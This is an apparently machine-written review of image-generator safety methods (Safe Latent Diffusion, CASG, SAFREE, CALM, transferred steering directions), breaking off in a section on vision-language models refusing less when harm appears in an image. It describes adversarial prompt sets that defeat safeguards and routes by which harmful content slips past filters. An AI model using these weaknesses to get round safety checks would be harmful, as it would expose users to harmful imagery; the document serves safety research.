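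Xiang and colleagues explain the results with two properties of the corrections. The first is directional inconsistency: corrections for different harms point in different or even opposite directions, so guidance for the wrong harm may push the image in an unhelpful direction. The second is directional attenuation, which means that several corrections partly cancel when combined.

Their evidence for inconsistency is a set of three-dimensional plots in which the category directions spread apart and change their relative positions during denoising. The plots use principal component analysis, which picks the few dimensions along which the vectors vary most. The standard version first subtracts the average vector, so the centred vectors sum to zero. If the authors used this version, some arrows would have to point in opposing directions even if the original vectors were nearly parallel. Cosine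 similarities between the vectors in the full space would be better evidence.

To measure attenuation, they calculate a "retention ratio" for each category at each step by projecting the combined direction onto the category's direction and dividing by the length of the combined direction. This ratio is the cosine similarity between the two directions. Suppose the directions for two harms are (3, 0) and (−3, 4). Their average is (0, 2), which has a cosine of zero with the first, so the combined correction would do nothing to reduce the first harm. On sexual prompts, the ratio for the sexual direction was notably low.

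However, SLD feeds all the keywords to the text encoder as one string and makes a single noise prediction from it, rather than averaging separate directions. Sexual terms could lose influence because they are a small part of a long string, even if no directions oppose each other, and the low cosine similarity fits either explanation.

Experiments that do add separate directions showed less interference. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) learned vectors such as "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence" and added them to activations in the middle of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Adding both lowered the share of images flagged in all seven I2P categories, including hate (from 41% to 29%) and harassment (from 34% to 18%). Adding more vectors removed more harmful content but also reduced image quality. A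 sum of full-length vectors can keep growing as categories are added, which may explain why the benefit didn't fade. Li and colleagues also found it hard to learn a single general "safety" vector, so their results don't suggest that the harms share one direction.

*SEGA* (2023), a later guidance method from the group behind SLD, changes only the components of the noise prediction that respond most strongly to a concept, typically 1% to 5% of them. When the researchers added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard to portraits at once, all four edits succeeded in 91% of images. Guiding away from SLD's harm concepts reduced the share of images flagged from 29% to 4% on I2P's sexual prompts and from 42% to 14% on its violence prompts. Facial features may be easier to separate than harms, but these results suggest that the conflict may depend partly on how much of the prediction each correction changes.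 Nobody has tested this by using sparse guidance to repeat Xiang and colleagues' comparison.

### Why violence prompts responded to everything

Xiang and colleagues scored images from sexual prompts with NudeNet and images from violence prompts with the broader Q16. Hate guidance can lower a NudeNet score only by clothing or removing the people, but it may lower a Q16 score just by making the picture blander.

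A supplementary test supports this reading. When the team used bare category names as keywords, the harmful rate on violence prompts fell from 52.8% to 34.6% with "hate", 34.8% with "sexual content" and 34.6% with "illegal activity". Three different harms are unlikely to overlap with violence by almost the same amount. A simpler explanation is that strong guidance away from almost anything lowers the Q16 rate by about 18 points. Guiding images away from a harmless word such as "furniture" would test this.

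The same comparison suggests why illegal-activity guidance did so well in the main experiment. The more detailed keyword lists include "weapons" alongside theft and vandalism, apparently as part of illegal activity. The rate on violence prompts was 18.6% or 19.4% with those lists, compared with 34.6% with the category name alone. Much of the apparent transfer from illegal activity to violence may therefore come from steering images away from weapons.

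The choice of keywords mattered for sexual prompts too. The single word "violence" cut the harmful rate to 32.9%, while longer lists of violence terms left it at 58% to 59%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Hate guidance with the most detailed list, of 42 terms, left the rate practically unchanged at 67.4%. Combining all the categories gave 25.8%, slightly lower than the 28.2% from hate and sexual guidance together, so adding categories did not always weaken the correction.

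### Other models and guidance in text space

The team repeated the experiment with SAFREE, which projects harmful components out of the prompt's embedding, and with Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer. The figures are again percentages of harmful images.

| Guidance away from | SAFREE: sexual prompts | SAFREE: violence prompts | SD 3: sexual prompts | SD 3: violence prompts |
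|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Hate | 72.6 | 41.0 | 50.2 | 30.4 |
| Sexual content | 32.6 | 34.6 | 7.8 | 33.0 |
| Violence | 68.8 | 22.0 | 40.4 | 22.8 |
| Illegal activity | 67.6 | 31.0 | 43.8 | 33.4 |
| Hate and sexual content | 41.0 | 31.0 | 13.2 | 30.2 |
| All categories | 63.0 | 26.6 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

Guidance for the matching category gave the lowest harm rate in every comparison, and mismatched guidance again helped much more on violence prompts than on sexual ones. The rest of the account has less support. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance for no category increased harm. Combining all the categories in that model still removed almost two thirds of the harmful images from sexual prompts, and it worked nearly as well on violence prompts as violence guidance alone. Combining categories did severely weaken the correction with SAFREE on sexual prompts, where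 it lowered the harm rate by only 4.2 points.

### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues propose using only one category's correction at a time. Their method, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), computes a guidance vector for the prompt and one for each category at every denoising step:

prompt guidance = ε(z, c) − ε(z)

category guidance = ε(z, hᵢ) − ε(z)

It then picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's vector and runs SLD with only that category's keywords. The choice can change from step to step as the image develops. The SAFREE version instead picks the category that would remove the most from the prompt's embedding.

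CASG reduces the harmful rate "by up to 15.4%", according to its abstract. This figure is in percentage points. On T2VSafetyBench, the rate fell from 25.2% with ordinary SLD to 9.8% with CASG, a relative reduction of about 61%. The gains on the other benchmarks were smaller.

| Benchmark | SLD | GPT-4o chooses once, then SLD | CASG with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | 25.2 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
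| Unsafe Diffusion | 15.7 | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| I2P | 12.7 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| CoProv2 | 7.1 | not reported | 3.9 |

The largest gain also depends on the keywords. Replacing them with synonyms lowered plain SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 14.8%, about two thirds of that gain. Adding CASG then lowered the rate by only another 4.2 points.

The middle column comes from a variant in which GPT-4o reads the prompt and assigns it one category before generation. On T2VSafetyBench, this variant achieved most of CASG's gain, so choosing a single category seems to matter more there than revising the choice at each step. On Unsafe Diffusion, it did worse than plain SLD. The authors attribute this to misclassified prompts and the fixed choice. Unsafe Diffusion also includes political content, which doesn't fit any of the seven categories. A cleaner test of revising the category at each step would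 apply CASG's own cosine rule once and keep the result.

On I2P, CASG's gains were concentrated in sexual content. It left 6.1% of images from sexual prompts flagged, a relative reduction of 61.2% from ordinary SLD, which implies a rate of about 15.7% for SLD. The rate therefore fell by almost 10 percentage points, compared with less than 3 in any other category and only 0.1 for harassment. As in the main experiment, sexual content depends most on having its own correction.

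CASG had little effect on the quality of harmless images, but it needs an extra noise prediction for each category. With seven categories, generation took 10.3 seconds per image instead of 4.0. CASG also selects exactly one category at every step, even if the prompt combines violence with sexual content or contains nothing harmful. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, allow several categories to be active at once and leave the image alone when none matches. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) uses the usual fixed list of harms, but at each step it applies a strong correction, a milder one that protects the rest of the prompt, or none.

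## Unsafe words in the text encoders of image generators

Safe Latent Diffusion corrects the noise predictions while an image forms. A safeguard can also act earlier, on the vectors that the text encoder makes from the prompt. In *SAFREE*, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed finding the "toxic" subspace of the encoder's vector space and projecting the prompt away from it. A single safeguard of this kind could cover every harm category only if unsafe words occupied a small common region of that space.

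### How SAFREE edits a prompt

The user picks a concept to block and supplies keywords for it, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" for nudity. The vectors for these keywords span the toxic subspace. To find the words in a prompt that bring it close to this subspace, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time and averages the vectors of the others:

distance without token i = length of (I − P) × (average of the other tokens)

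The matrix P projects a vector onto the toxic subspace, so I − P keeps only the part outside it. If leaving out a token puts the rest of the prompt unusually far from the subspace, that token probably moved the prompt toward it. SAFREE flags the token if this distance is more than 1% above the average distance found by leaving out each of the other tokens in turn.

SAFREE then deletes the part of each flagged token's vector that lies in the toxic subspace. A second projection keeps the result close to the original prompt, although this can put back some of the toxic part. SAFREE uses the edited prompt for only 5 to 9 denoising steps, depending on how much the projection changed it. It also adjusts the image features directly during those steps.

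On nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a set designed to defeat safeguards, SAFREE cut the attack success rate from 83.1% to 11.4% in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Projection may not be essential. Replacing the flagged tokens with blanks gave success rates of 43.0% and 51.2% on two other prompt sets, compared with 41.7% and 59.7% for projection. The subspace seems to matter more for finding unsafe words than for choosing their replacements.

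The results also varied by category. In the video generator CogVideoX, SAFREE lowered the share of unsafe videos from 76% to 30% for sexual content, but only from 80% to 59% for violence and from 73% to 64% for racism.

Yoon and colleagues support their approach by showing that Ring-A-Bell prompts lie closer to the nudity subspace than ordinary image captions do. This is evidence that nudity has a subspace, which is a much weaker claim than that all harms share one. SAFREE was far less effective on sexual prompts when Xiang and colleagues gave it keywords for all seven categories. The harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench also varied with the wording of the keywords, from 36.2% to 49.4% across four versions of the list.

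### Testing for a common subspace

Park and colleagues tested the idea of a common subspace directly in *Keep It CALM*. They had ChatGPT write 30 terms for each of the seven I2P categories, such as "bigotry" for hate and "ambush" for violence. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 turned each term into a vector of 768 numbers. For comparison, they also used unrelated benign categories, such as food and animals, and groups of dog breeds, which should have much more in common with each other than the unrelated categories do.

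They compared the categories' subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Averaging the squared cosines of these angles gives an overlap score, which is 1 for identical subspaces. The table shows averages for subspaces of 4 to 12 dimensions.

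| Subspaces compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Random (expected value) | about 0.01 |
| Unrelated benign categories | 0.021 |
| Unsafe categories | 0.028 |
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |

By this measure, hate and violence are hardly more similar than food and animals. But even the dog-breed groups were nearly perpendicular, with a typical angle of about 74 degrees, compared with 80 for the unsafe categories.

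The subspaces also depended on the choice of terms. Two sets of five terms from the same unsafe category gave subspaces with an overlap of 0.342, which rose to 0.563 with ten terms per set and 0.646 with twenty. Benign categories were slightly more consistent, at 0.372, 0.618 and 0.728. The paper says the two sets shared no terms, but this is impossible for sets of twenty from a list of 30, so the twenty-term figures must have been obtained some other way.

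Next, the team fitted a subspace to six unsafe categories and checked how well it covered the seventh. Coverage is the average share of a term's squared length that lies inside the subspace:

transfer ratio = coverage of the held-out category / coverage of the six fitted categories

If the subspace covers 80% of the fitted terms' squared length and 40% of the held-out terms', the ratio of held-out to fitted coverage is 0.5. Coverage of the held-out category stayed far below that of the others, and adding dimensions did not close the gap. But this comparison favours the fitted categories, because a subspace of 180 dimensions can contain all 180 fitted terms exactly, even if the words were chosen at random. New terms from the same six categories would have been a fairer comparison.

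### An effective rank of 187

The team also estimated how many directions the unsafe terms occupy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along component j. Ten components with equal shares give an effective rank of 10, and unequal shares give a lower one. The effective rank was about 22 for a single category and 187.47 for all seven together. Park and colleagues conclude that a safeguard would have to remove very many directions to cover all unsafe terms.

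The number of terms limits these figures, because a set of vectors can't span more dimensions than it has members. The team subtracted the average vector first, which lowers the limit by one, to 29 dimensions for a category of 30 terms and 209 for the pooled 210. A single category reached about three quarters of its limit, and the pooled set reached 90%.

Any varied list of words might come just as close. The appendix compares the overlap of benign and unsafe categories but gives no effective rank for the benign ones, so 187.47 is not evidence that unsafe words are unusually diverse. The two figures are also inconsistent. With the formula above, seven categories at 22 each could reach at most 160 when pooled (7 × 22, plus 6 for the differences between their averages). A pooled value of 187.47 would require about 26 per category.

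### One boundary around varied content

Park and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general benign ones. It detected 94.5% of unsafe terms not seen in training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general benign terms. So unsafe terms have something in common that a single direction can capture, despite the low overlap and high effective rank.

These results are compatible because the team subtracted each category's average before measuring overlap and effective rank. Suppose the first of the 768 numbers is 5 for every unsafe term and 0 for every harmless one, while the other 767 depend on the term's particular meaning. A classifier can separate the groups by the first number alone. But subtracting a category's average turns that number into 0 for all its terms, so it affects neither measure. The language-model probes with an effective rank of 1 kept this kind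 of shared component because each one compared harmful with harmless text.

The shared component may not be purely about harm. The general benign terms are mostly concrete nouns like "river" and "umbrella", while the harassment and hate lists contain many adjectives like "belittling" and "intolerant", so the classifier could have partly learned to separate adjectives from concrete nouns. The unseen terms came from the same seven categories as the training terms, so the 94.5% doesn't show that the boundary extends to a new kind of harm.

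The classifier did worse on 150 allowed terms from subjects close to unsafe ones, such as combat sports, medical emergencies and butchery, flagging 27.0% of them as unsafe. Two of the terms, "bleeding" and "skinning", also appear on the unsafe lists, but this overlap accounts for very little of the error.

Projecting out a pooled unsafe subspace also damaged these safety-adjacent terms. The researchers compared each term's ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary before and after the projection. The neighbours of unsafe terms changed most, followed by those of safety-adjacent terms and then those of general terms. Removing more dimensions increased the damage to both benign groups. The order was the same in a T5 encoder and in the larger CLIP encoder that SDXL uses.

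A safeguard based on projection therefore involves a trade-off. In the example above, deleting only the first number would hide "gore" from the classifier but leave nearly all of the word's meaning available to the generator. Removing that meaning too would require deleting directions that the encoder also uses to represent "surgery" and "butcher".

### Correcting only the categories in the prompt

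Park and colleagues' own safeguard, CALM, pairs each unsafe term with a benign one, such as "shooting" with "photography" and "beating" with "drumming". For each pair it computes a margin:

margin = cosine(prompt, unsafe term) − cosine(prompt, benign term)

If a prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "shooting" and 0.25 with "photography", the margin of 0.05 counts as evidence of violence. CALM combines the margins within each category, giving the most weight to the largest, and selects up to three categories with positive scores.

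For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe terms and their benign partners to get one direction. If a token lies on the unsafe side of a boundary along that direction, CALM moves it to the boundary. It leaves other tokens unchanged. During the first 30% of denoising steps, it also removes the part of the prompt's guidance that points from the benign terms toward the unsafe ones.

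The table shows the percentage of Ring-A-Bell prompts that still produced nudity, according to NudeNet.

| Image generator | Unmodified | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7 | 64.6 | 27.8 | 7.6 |
| SDXL | 69.6 | 70.9 | 30.4 | 24.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 43.0 |
| SANA 1.5 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0 | 55.7 | 32.9 | 19.0 |

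CALM had the lowest rate in every generator, although SAFREE combined with SGF, another guidance method, matched its 7.6% in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test covers only nudity, so it provides little evidence about whether CALM handles varied harms better.

Two broader tests used a vision-language model as the judge. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM cut the average unsafe rate across the seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%. With a second judge, CALM's lead over Safe Latent Diffusion plus SGF almost disappeared. On ViSU, a dataset with 20 harm categories, the unsafe rate was 32.0% without a safeguard, 20.5% with SAFREE and 11.5% with CALM. Safe-CLIP, a text encoder fine-tuned on ViSU's training data, had the lowest rate, at 9.0%.

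The benefit of CALM's category selection is less clear. In a small comparison with 30 prompts per trial, the success rate was 45.6% after projecting out one pooled subspace, 10.0% with CALM's text correction alone, and 6.7% with the full method. But the rate was also 6.7% when CALM could use all seven categories instead of three. Pairing unsafe terms with benign ones may matter more than limiting the number of categories.

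CALM also needed few terms, doing about as well with seven or eight pairs per category as with all 30. It builds at most seven directions from terms that supposedly occupy 187, so correcting a prompt evidently takes far fewer directions than describing every unsafe word.

### Removing one unsafe direction

If a shared direction marks text as unsafe without carrying its content, removing that direction should have little effect on the images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (May 2026) report a result that fits this prediction in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image generator on datasets with different proportions of unsafe images. Even the version trained without any images that their filter flagged as unsafe produced unsafe images for 16.6% of test prompts, nine tenths of which were adversarial.

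The text encoder was T5-Gemma, a language model that stayed frozen while the generator trained. To find out whether it was responsible, the team subtracted the average embedding of 400 safe prompts from that of 400 unsafe ones. They then removed the resulting direction from the encoder's output and generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts.

| Direction removed | Unsafe images | 95% margin of error |
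|---|---|---|
| None | 15.58% | ±1.11 |
| Unsafe direction | 16.82% | ±1.15 |
| Random direction | 15.43% | ±1.11 |

Removing the unsafe direction did not reduce unsafe images. The margins of error were calculated as if all 4,096 images were independent, but 57% of the prompts produced no unsafe images with any seed, so the true uncertainty about other prompts is probably larger. The experiment also tested only one direction, in a generator trained on almost no unsafe images. Removing a larger subspace, or using a generator trained on more of them, might give a different result.

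Replacing the whole encoder did reduce the unsafe rate, from 14.7% with ordinary CLIP to 9.6% with Safe-CLIP among generators trained on the same filtered data. Retraining an encoder can change how it represents many unsafe meanings, whereas removing one direction leaves most of them in place. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining risk to the generator itself, which can combine things it learned from safe images into an unsafe one.

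### Harm from combinations of safe concepts

Some prompts contain no unsafe words to remove. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 pairs of harmless concepts that suggest something harmful together, such as a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use. FLUX.1 drew both concepts for 99.35% of these prompts and avoided the harmful combination in only 1.57% of cases. Older generators avoided it more often, but largely because they failed to draw one of the concepts.

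The team then looked for signs that the models represented the combinations as unsafe. In FLUX.1, attention maps, which show the parts of an image that each word influences, highlighted the separate objects but nothing for the harmful relation. In a plot of the finished images' CLIP embeddings, the combined scenes lay near or between the images of their separate concepts and did not form an unsafe cluster. Their embeddings were also close to the names of the safe concepts, but not necessarily to descriptions of the harm.

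This evidence doesn't come from the text encoder's vectors and can't rule out a weaker signal. Attention maps follow individual words, but no word in the prompt names the harm. The plot uses t-SNE, which can miss a direction that a trained classifier would find. One image detector caught 21% of the harmful combinations before training on such examples. After training, it caught 68% of those involving concept pairs it had not seen.

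The prompts also contained some signal. A text filter called NSFW-T flagged 83% of the harmful combinations, but the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report implies that it also flagged about 35% of the safe examples.

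## Carrying a language model's safety direction into image generators

When Friedrich and colleagues removed a single unsafe direction from a T5-Gemma text encoder, the generator produced as many unsafe images as before. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, instead took a safety direction from a language model, translated it into the vector space of an image generator's text encoder and added it to every prompt. This greatly reduced harmful images in four generators, so the contrast between text and image models seems less clear-cut.

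### From paired prompts to a steering direction

The prompts come from *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), which has a dataset of 2,300 prompt pairs in six categories: hate, violence, sexual content, illegal activity, humiliation and disturbing content. The two prompts in a pair describe similar scenes, such as a spiderweb tattoo on someone's elbow and the same tattoo with a swastika in the centre.

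Poppi and colleagues ran 1,000 of these pairs through a language model and averaged the final-layer activations over each prompt's tokens. The safety direction is the average difference:

v = average over pairs of (safe activation − unsafe activation)

It depends on the content of the prompts, so it is not a refusal direction.

The team then needed a map T from the language model's vector space to the text encoder's. They ran 27,000 benign texts (Wikipedia passages and image captions) through both models and fitted T to predict the encoder's vector for each text from the language model's. They tried a rotation, which can turn the space but not stretch it; a linear map fitted by ridge regression, which can also stretch it; and a small neural network. Fitting these maps requires no unsafe prompts, although Wikipedia covers wars and crimes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model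 Embeddings* (2025) had already used a linear map to move steering vectors between Llama 3 models of different sizes.

A map can change a direction's length arbitrarily, so the team set the length separately:

steered token = token + α × β × |v| × T(v) / |T(v)|

Here β is the typical length of benign vectors in the encoder divided by their typical length in the language model, and α is the steering strength. If v has length 4 and β is 2, the transferred direction has length 8 whichever map produced it. Without this rescaling, steering was consistently weaker.

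### Harmful images before and after

The source models were Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged when the generators were given I2P prompts. α was 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the other generators. The "native" direction comes from safe and unsafe prompts in the target's own encoder. The "category names" direction is the encoder's vector for a string of the six category names.

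| Direction | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Category names | 14.9 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 28.3 |
| Native | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| Llama, rotation | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama, ridge | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama, neural network | 11.4 | 12.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 |
| Mistral, rotation | 3.3 | 3.7 | 14.1 | 0.5 |
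| Mistral, ridge | 10.6 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 10.8 |
| Mistral, neural network | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5, rotation | 8.9 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5, ridge | 15.0 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.5, neural network | 14.3 | 14.9 | 16.3 | 11.3 |

Every source model worked with every target. Ridge regression and the neural network came fairly close to the native direction, and rotation beat it in 11 of 12 cases. However, the native direction has its own length, so the same α may give a weaker push, and rotation often damaged images more. This result therefore doesn't mean that a language model has a better safety direction than the encoder itself.

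The team measured that damage on 5,000 ordinary captions. The next table gives FID, which measures how far generated images are from a reference set, so lower is better.

| Direction | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 34.5 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| Random | 31.8 | 36.6 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| Native | 35.3 | 43.5 | 34.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama, rotation | 34.4 | 49.1 | 43.1 | 73.5 |
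| Llama, ridge | 35.5 | 42.4 | 33.9 | 42.2 |

In Z-Image-Turbo, rotation nearly eliminated flagged images but more than doubled FID. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, also fell from 0.319 to 0.249. Rotation worked best in FLUX.1 Schnell, where Llama's direction resulted in fewer harmful images and slightly better image quality than the native direction. Ridge regression reduced image quality about as much as the native direction did in all four generators.

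A random direction also cut the harmful rate by more than 40% in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so some of the safety direction's benefit in those models probably comes simply from disturbing the encoder. A random direction had little effect in the FLUX models, so their results are better evidence that the choice of direction matters. The quality scores come from ordinary captions, and neither detector checks whether an image still shows the rest of what an I2P prompt describes. The only evidence on this is the paper's example images, which mostly preserve the scene.

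Chrabąszcz and colleagues argue that linear steering often looks safe because it ruins the images. One linear method they tested eliminated unsafe images in a generator called Infinity, but the CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.07. Steering with the plain difference of averages, which is closer to what Poppi's team used, did much less damage. In Z-Image, it cut the unsafe rate from 33.9% to 10.9%, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.35 to 0.34.

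Larger source models did not improve the results. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 performed about the same as the 9-billion-parameter one. Larger Llama and Mistral models preserved images better but left a greater number of harmful ones.

The method also worked on the video generator Wan2.2. With Llama's direction and a rotation, the harmful rate was about 7% at α = 5, compared with about 75% at α = −3, which steers toward harm. The paper reports that the rate also fell relative to the unmodified generator, though the difference between these two figures overstates that improvement.

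### One direction or six

Poppi and colleagues tested whether one direction is enough by computing a separate direction for each of the six categories and comparing three ways of steering FLUX.1 Schnell. Their charts show the overall I2P rate but not separate rates for hate, violence or the other categories.

| Variant | What it adds to the prompt | Harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| Single | The average over all pairs | Generally the most of the three |
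| Uniform | The six category directions, weighted equally | In between |
| Oracle | Only the directions that match the prompt's I2P label | Usually the fewest |

The uniform variant is nearly the same as the single direction. If each category has the same number of pairs, the average of the six category averages equals the overall average, and after a linear map only the rescaling could make the two directions differ. The full dataset has 500 pairs each for sexual content, violence and illegal activity but only 200 for disturbing content, so the uniform variant may mainly change how much weight each category gets.

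The oracle result is more informative because the oracle's advantage suggests that the six directions differ. If they were all the same, choosing between them would make no difference. The paper also reports that the oracle variant matched captions about as well as the single direction did, but this is harder to interpret because ordinary captions have no harm label for choosing a direction.

The success of the single direction doesn't show that the six categories share one. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and each has length 1. The average contains one sixth of each, so at α = 5 it moves a prompt by 5/6 along every one of them. The average distance from an unsafe prompt to its safe partner is 1, so the single direction would cover five sixths of that distance for all six harms even if they had nothing in common. The oracle variant would move the prompt by 5 along the relevant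 direction, so its advantage could come from the larger move as well as from using the right direction.

The paper does not report the cosines between the six directions or the effect of the violence direction on sexual prompts. Both measurements would help to settle this.

The closest result to a single-category test comes from 1,000 adversarial prompts in the MMA-Diffusion benchmark. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, describe these prompts as mostly sexual. With Llama's single direction and ridge regression, the harmful rate fell from 27.9% to 6.4% in FLUX.1 Schnell and from 21.1% to 4.5% in FLUX.1 Dev. These are relative reductions of 77% and 79%, compared with 64% and 57% on I2P.

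A direction averaged over six harms worked well on sexual content. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, Safe Latent Diffusion lost most of its effect on sexual prompts when it combined all the categories. Averaging dilutes the direction, but a high α can make up for this, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion caps the weight of its correction.

### What the paired prompts measure

The single direction may be compatible with the effective rank of 187 that Park and colleagues found for unsafe terms. An encoder's representations of unsafe words could span many directions, and the average difference between its representations of safe and unsafe prompts could still be useful.

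Pairing cancels much of the content that the two prompts share, which a keyword list cannot do. Park and colleagues compared 16-dimensional edits and found that those based on differences between unsafe terms and their benign partners preserved harmless meanings better than those based on unsafe terms alone. Using only the categories relevant to the prompt preserved those meanings better still.

The pairs do not isolate harm perfectly. One contrasts a person chewing sugar-free gum with a close-up of rotting food in a decayed tooth. Many of the unsafe prompts are also more dramatic than their partners, so the average direction may partly steer images toward calmer scenes, which Q16 would be less likely to flag. Pairs that differ by a dramatic but harmless detail would test this.

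The method may also not depend on anything special about safety. Poppi and colleagues used the same procedure to remove public figures and brands, such as Taylor Swift and Adidas, from images. They show only examples, but these suggest that the maps can carry many kinds of meaning from one model to another.

### Text encoders and image layers

All this steering happens before the image-producing layers. In the FLUX models, it changes the output of T5-XXL, a language model that is one of their two text encoders. Wan2.2 uses a related model, Qwen-Image uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, and Z-Image-Turbo uses the language model Qwen3. The safety direction therefore moves from one language model to another, and the image layers receive an altered description. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also steers inside a language model, but in models that take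 images as input.

The differences between the three source models are consistent with this. With ridge regression, Qwen3.5's direction was the least effective in both FLUX models but slightly more effective than the other two in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, whose encoders also belong to the Qwen family.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered the text and image parts of two generators separately, using a small neural network to move unsafe activations toward safe ones. The table gives the percentage of images that an automatic judge classified as unsafe when the generators were given about 230 unsafe test prompts.

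| Part steered | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 31.7 |
| Text only | 2.2 | 30.4 |
| Image only | 35.7 | 33.0 |
| Both | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Steering the image part alone didn't help in either generator. In Z-Image, steering the text part alone worked better than steering both, although the paper concludes that steering both works best. In Infinity, neither part was enough on its own, but steering the image part helped when the text part was steered too.

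Xue and colleagues came closer to testing category transfer inside the image layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on differences between safe and harmful prompts from six of the seven I2P categories, leaving out sexual content, then used them to steer FLUX.1 Dev at different depths. In a second version, they adapted the autoencoders with 64 or 256 sexual examples. The figures are percentages of images flagged by Q16 or NudeNet.

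| Where they steered | Sexual prompts | Sexual, adapted | All prompts | All, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.5 | | 24.7 | |
| Text encoder | 13.9 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Middle layers | 16.2 | 11.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Late layers | 15.9 | 14.7 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

The paper concludes that the middle layers, where text and image information mix, contain safety features that transfer between categories. The adapted version worked best in those layers, but it had been given sexual examples. Without those examples, steering the middle layers barely reduced sexual images or harmful images overall, so the failure on sexual images is not evidence that the layers handle the harms separately. The result was clearer in the text encoder, where features learned from the other six categories reduced flagged images by 16% on sexual prompts, close to the 20% reduction across all prompts.

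## Text refusal applied to image inputs

A vision-language model takes in images and answers in text, so unlike an image generator it can refuse. In the usual design, as *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes it, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projection module converts them into the form of the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes these visual tokens alongside the words of the prompt. Its safety training has usually been in text, and developers add little with images, partly because harmful image data is harder to collect.

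A harmful picture leads to a refusal only if its visual tokens trigger the same processing as harmful words. Training on captions and ordinary questions teaches a model to describe pictures but does little to connect them with the refusals it learned from text.

### How far refusal falls

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests in text and in images, using 100 test samples and three models that reason before they answer. Each request came with the same short instruction, which told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

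| Model | Harm in text | Harm in image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3 | 39.2 | 13.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |

Much of the LLaVA-CoT gap comes from the instruction, which worked far better on text. Without it, the rates were 55.6% for text and 70.1% for images, a gap of 14.5 points. The wording also mattered, since the best of five other instructions lowered the image rate to 25.2%. LLaVA-CoT also received no image with the text requests and so ran without its multimodal reasoning mode, so the two conditions differed in more than where the harm appeared.

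*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image changes how often models refuse, so the presence or absence of an image could matter regardless of its content. In three of the five models tested, the refusal signal had already changed at the last input token, before the answer began.

Other comparisons included an image in both conditions. With harmful images from the HADES benchmark, five models refused 77% to 97% of requests when the accompanying text stated the harm, and 17% to 65% when it did not. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and also found that refusal depended mainly on the text. Nine refused fewer than 26% of harmful images paired with a benign question. Some of their answers may have been appropriate, because a benign question about a disturbing picture can be reasonable to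 answer.

The gap is sometimes reversed. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, attacks succeeded 47% of the time when the harmful content was in the text and 32% when it was in the image. These are averages over two sets of inputs, which may also differ in difficulty.

### Steering with a direction from text

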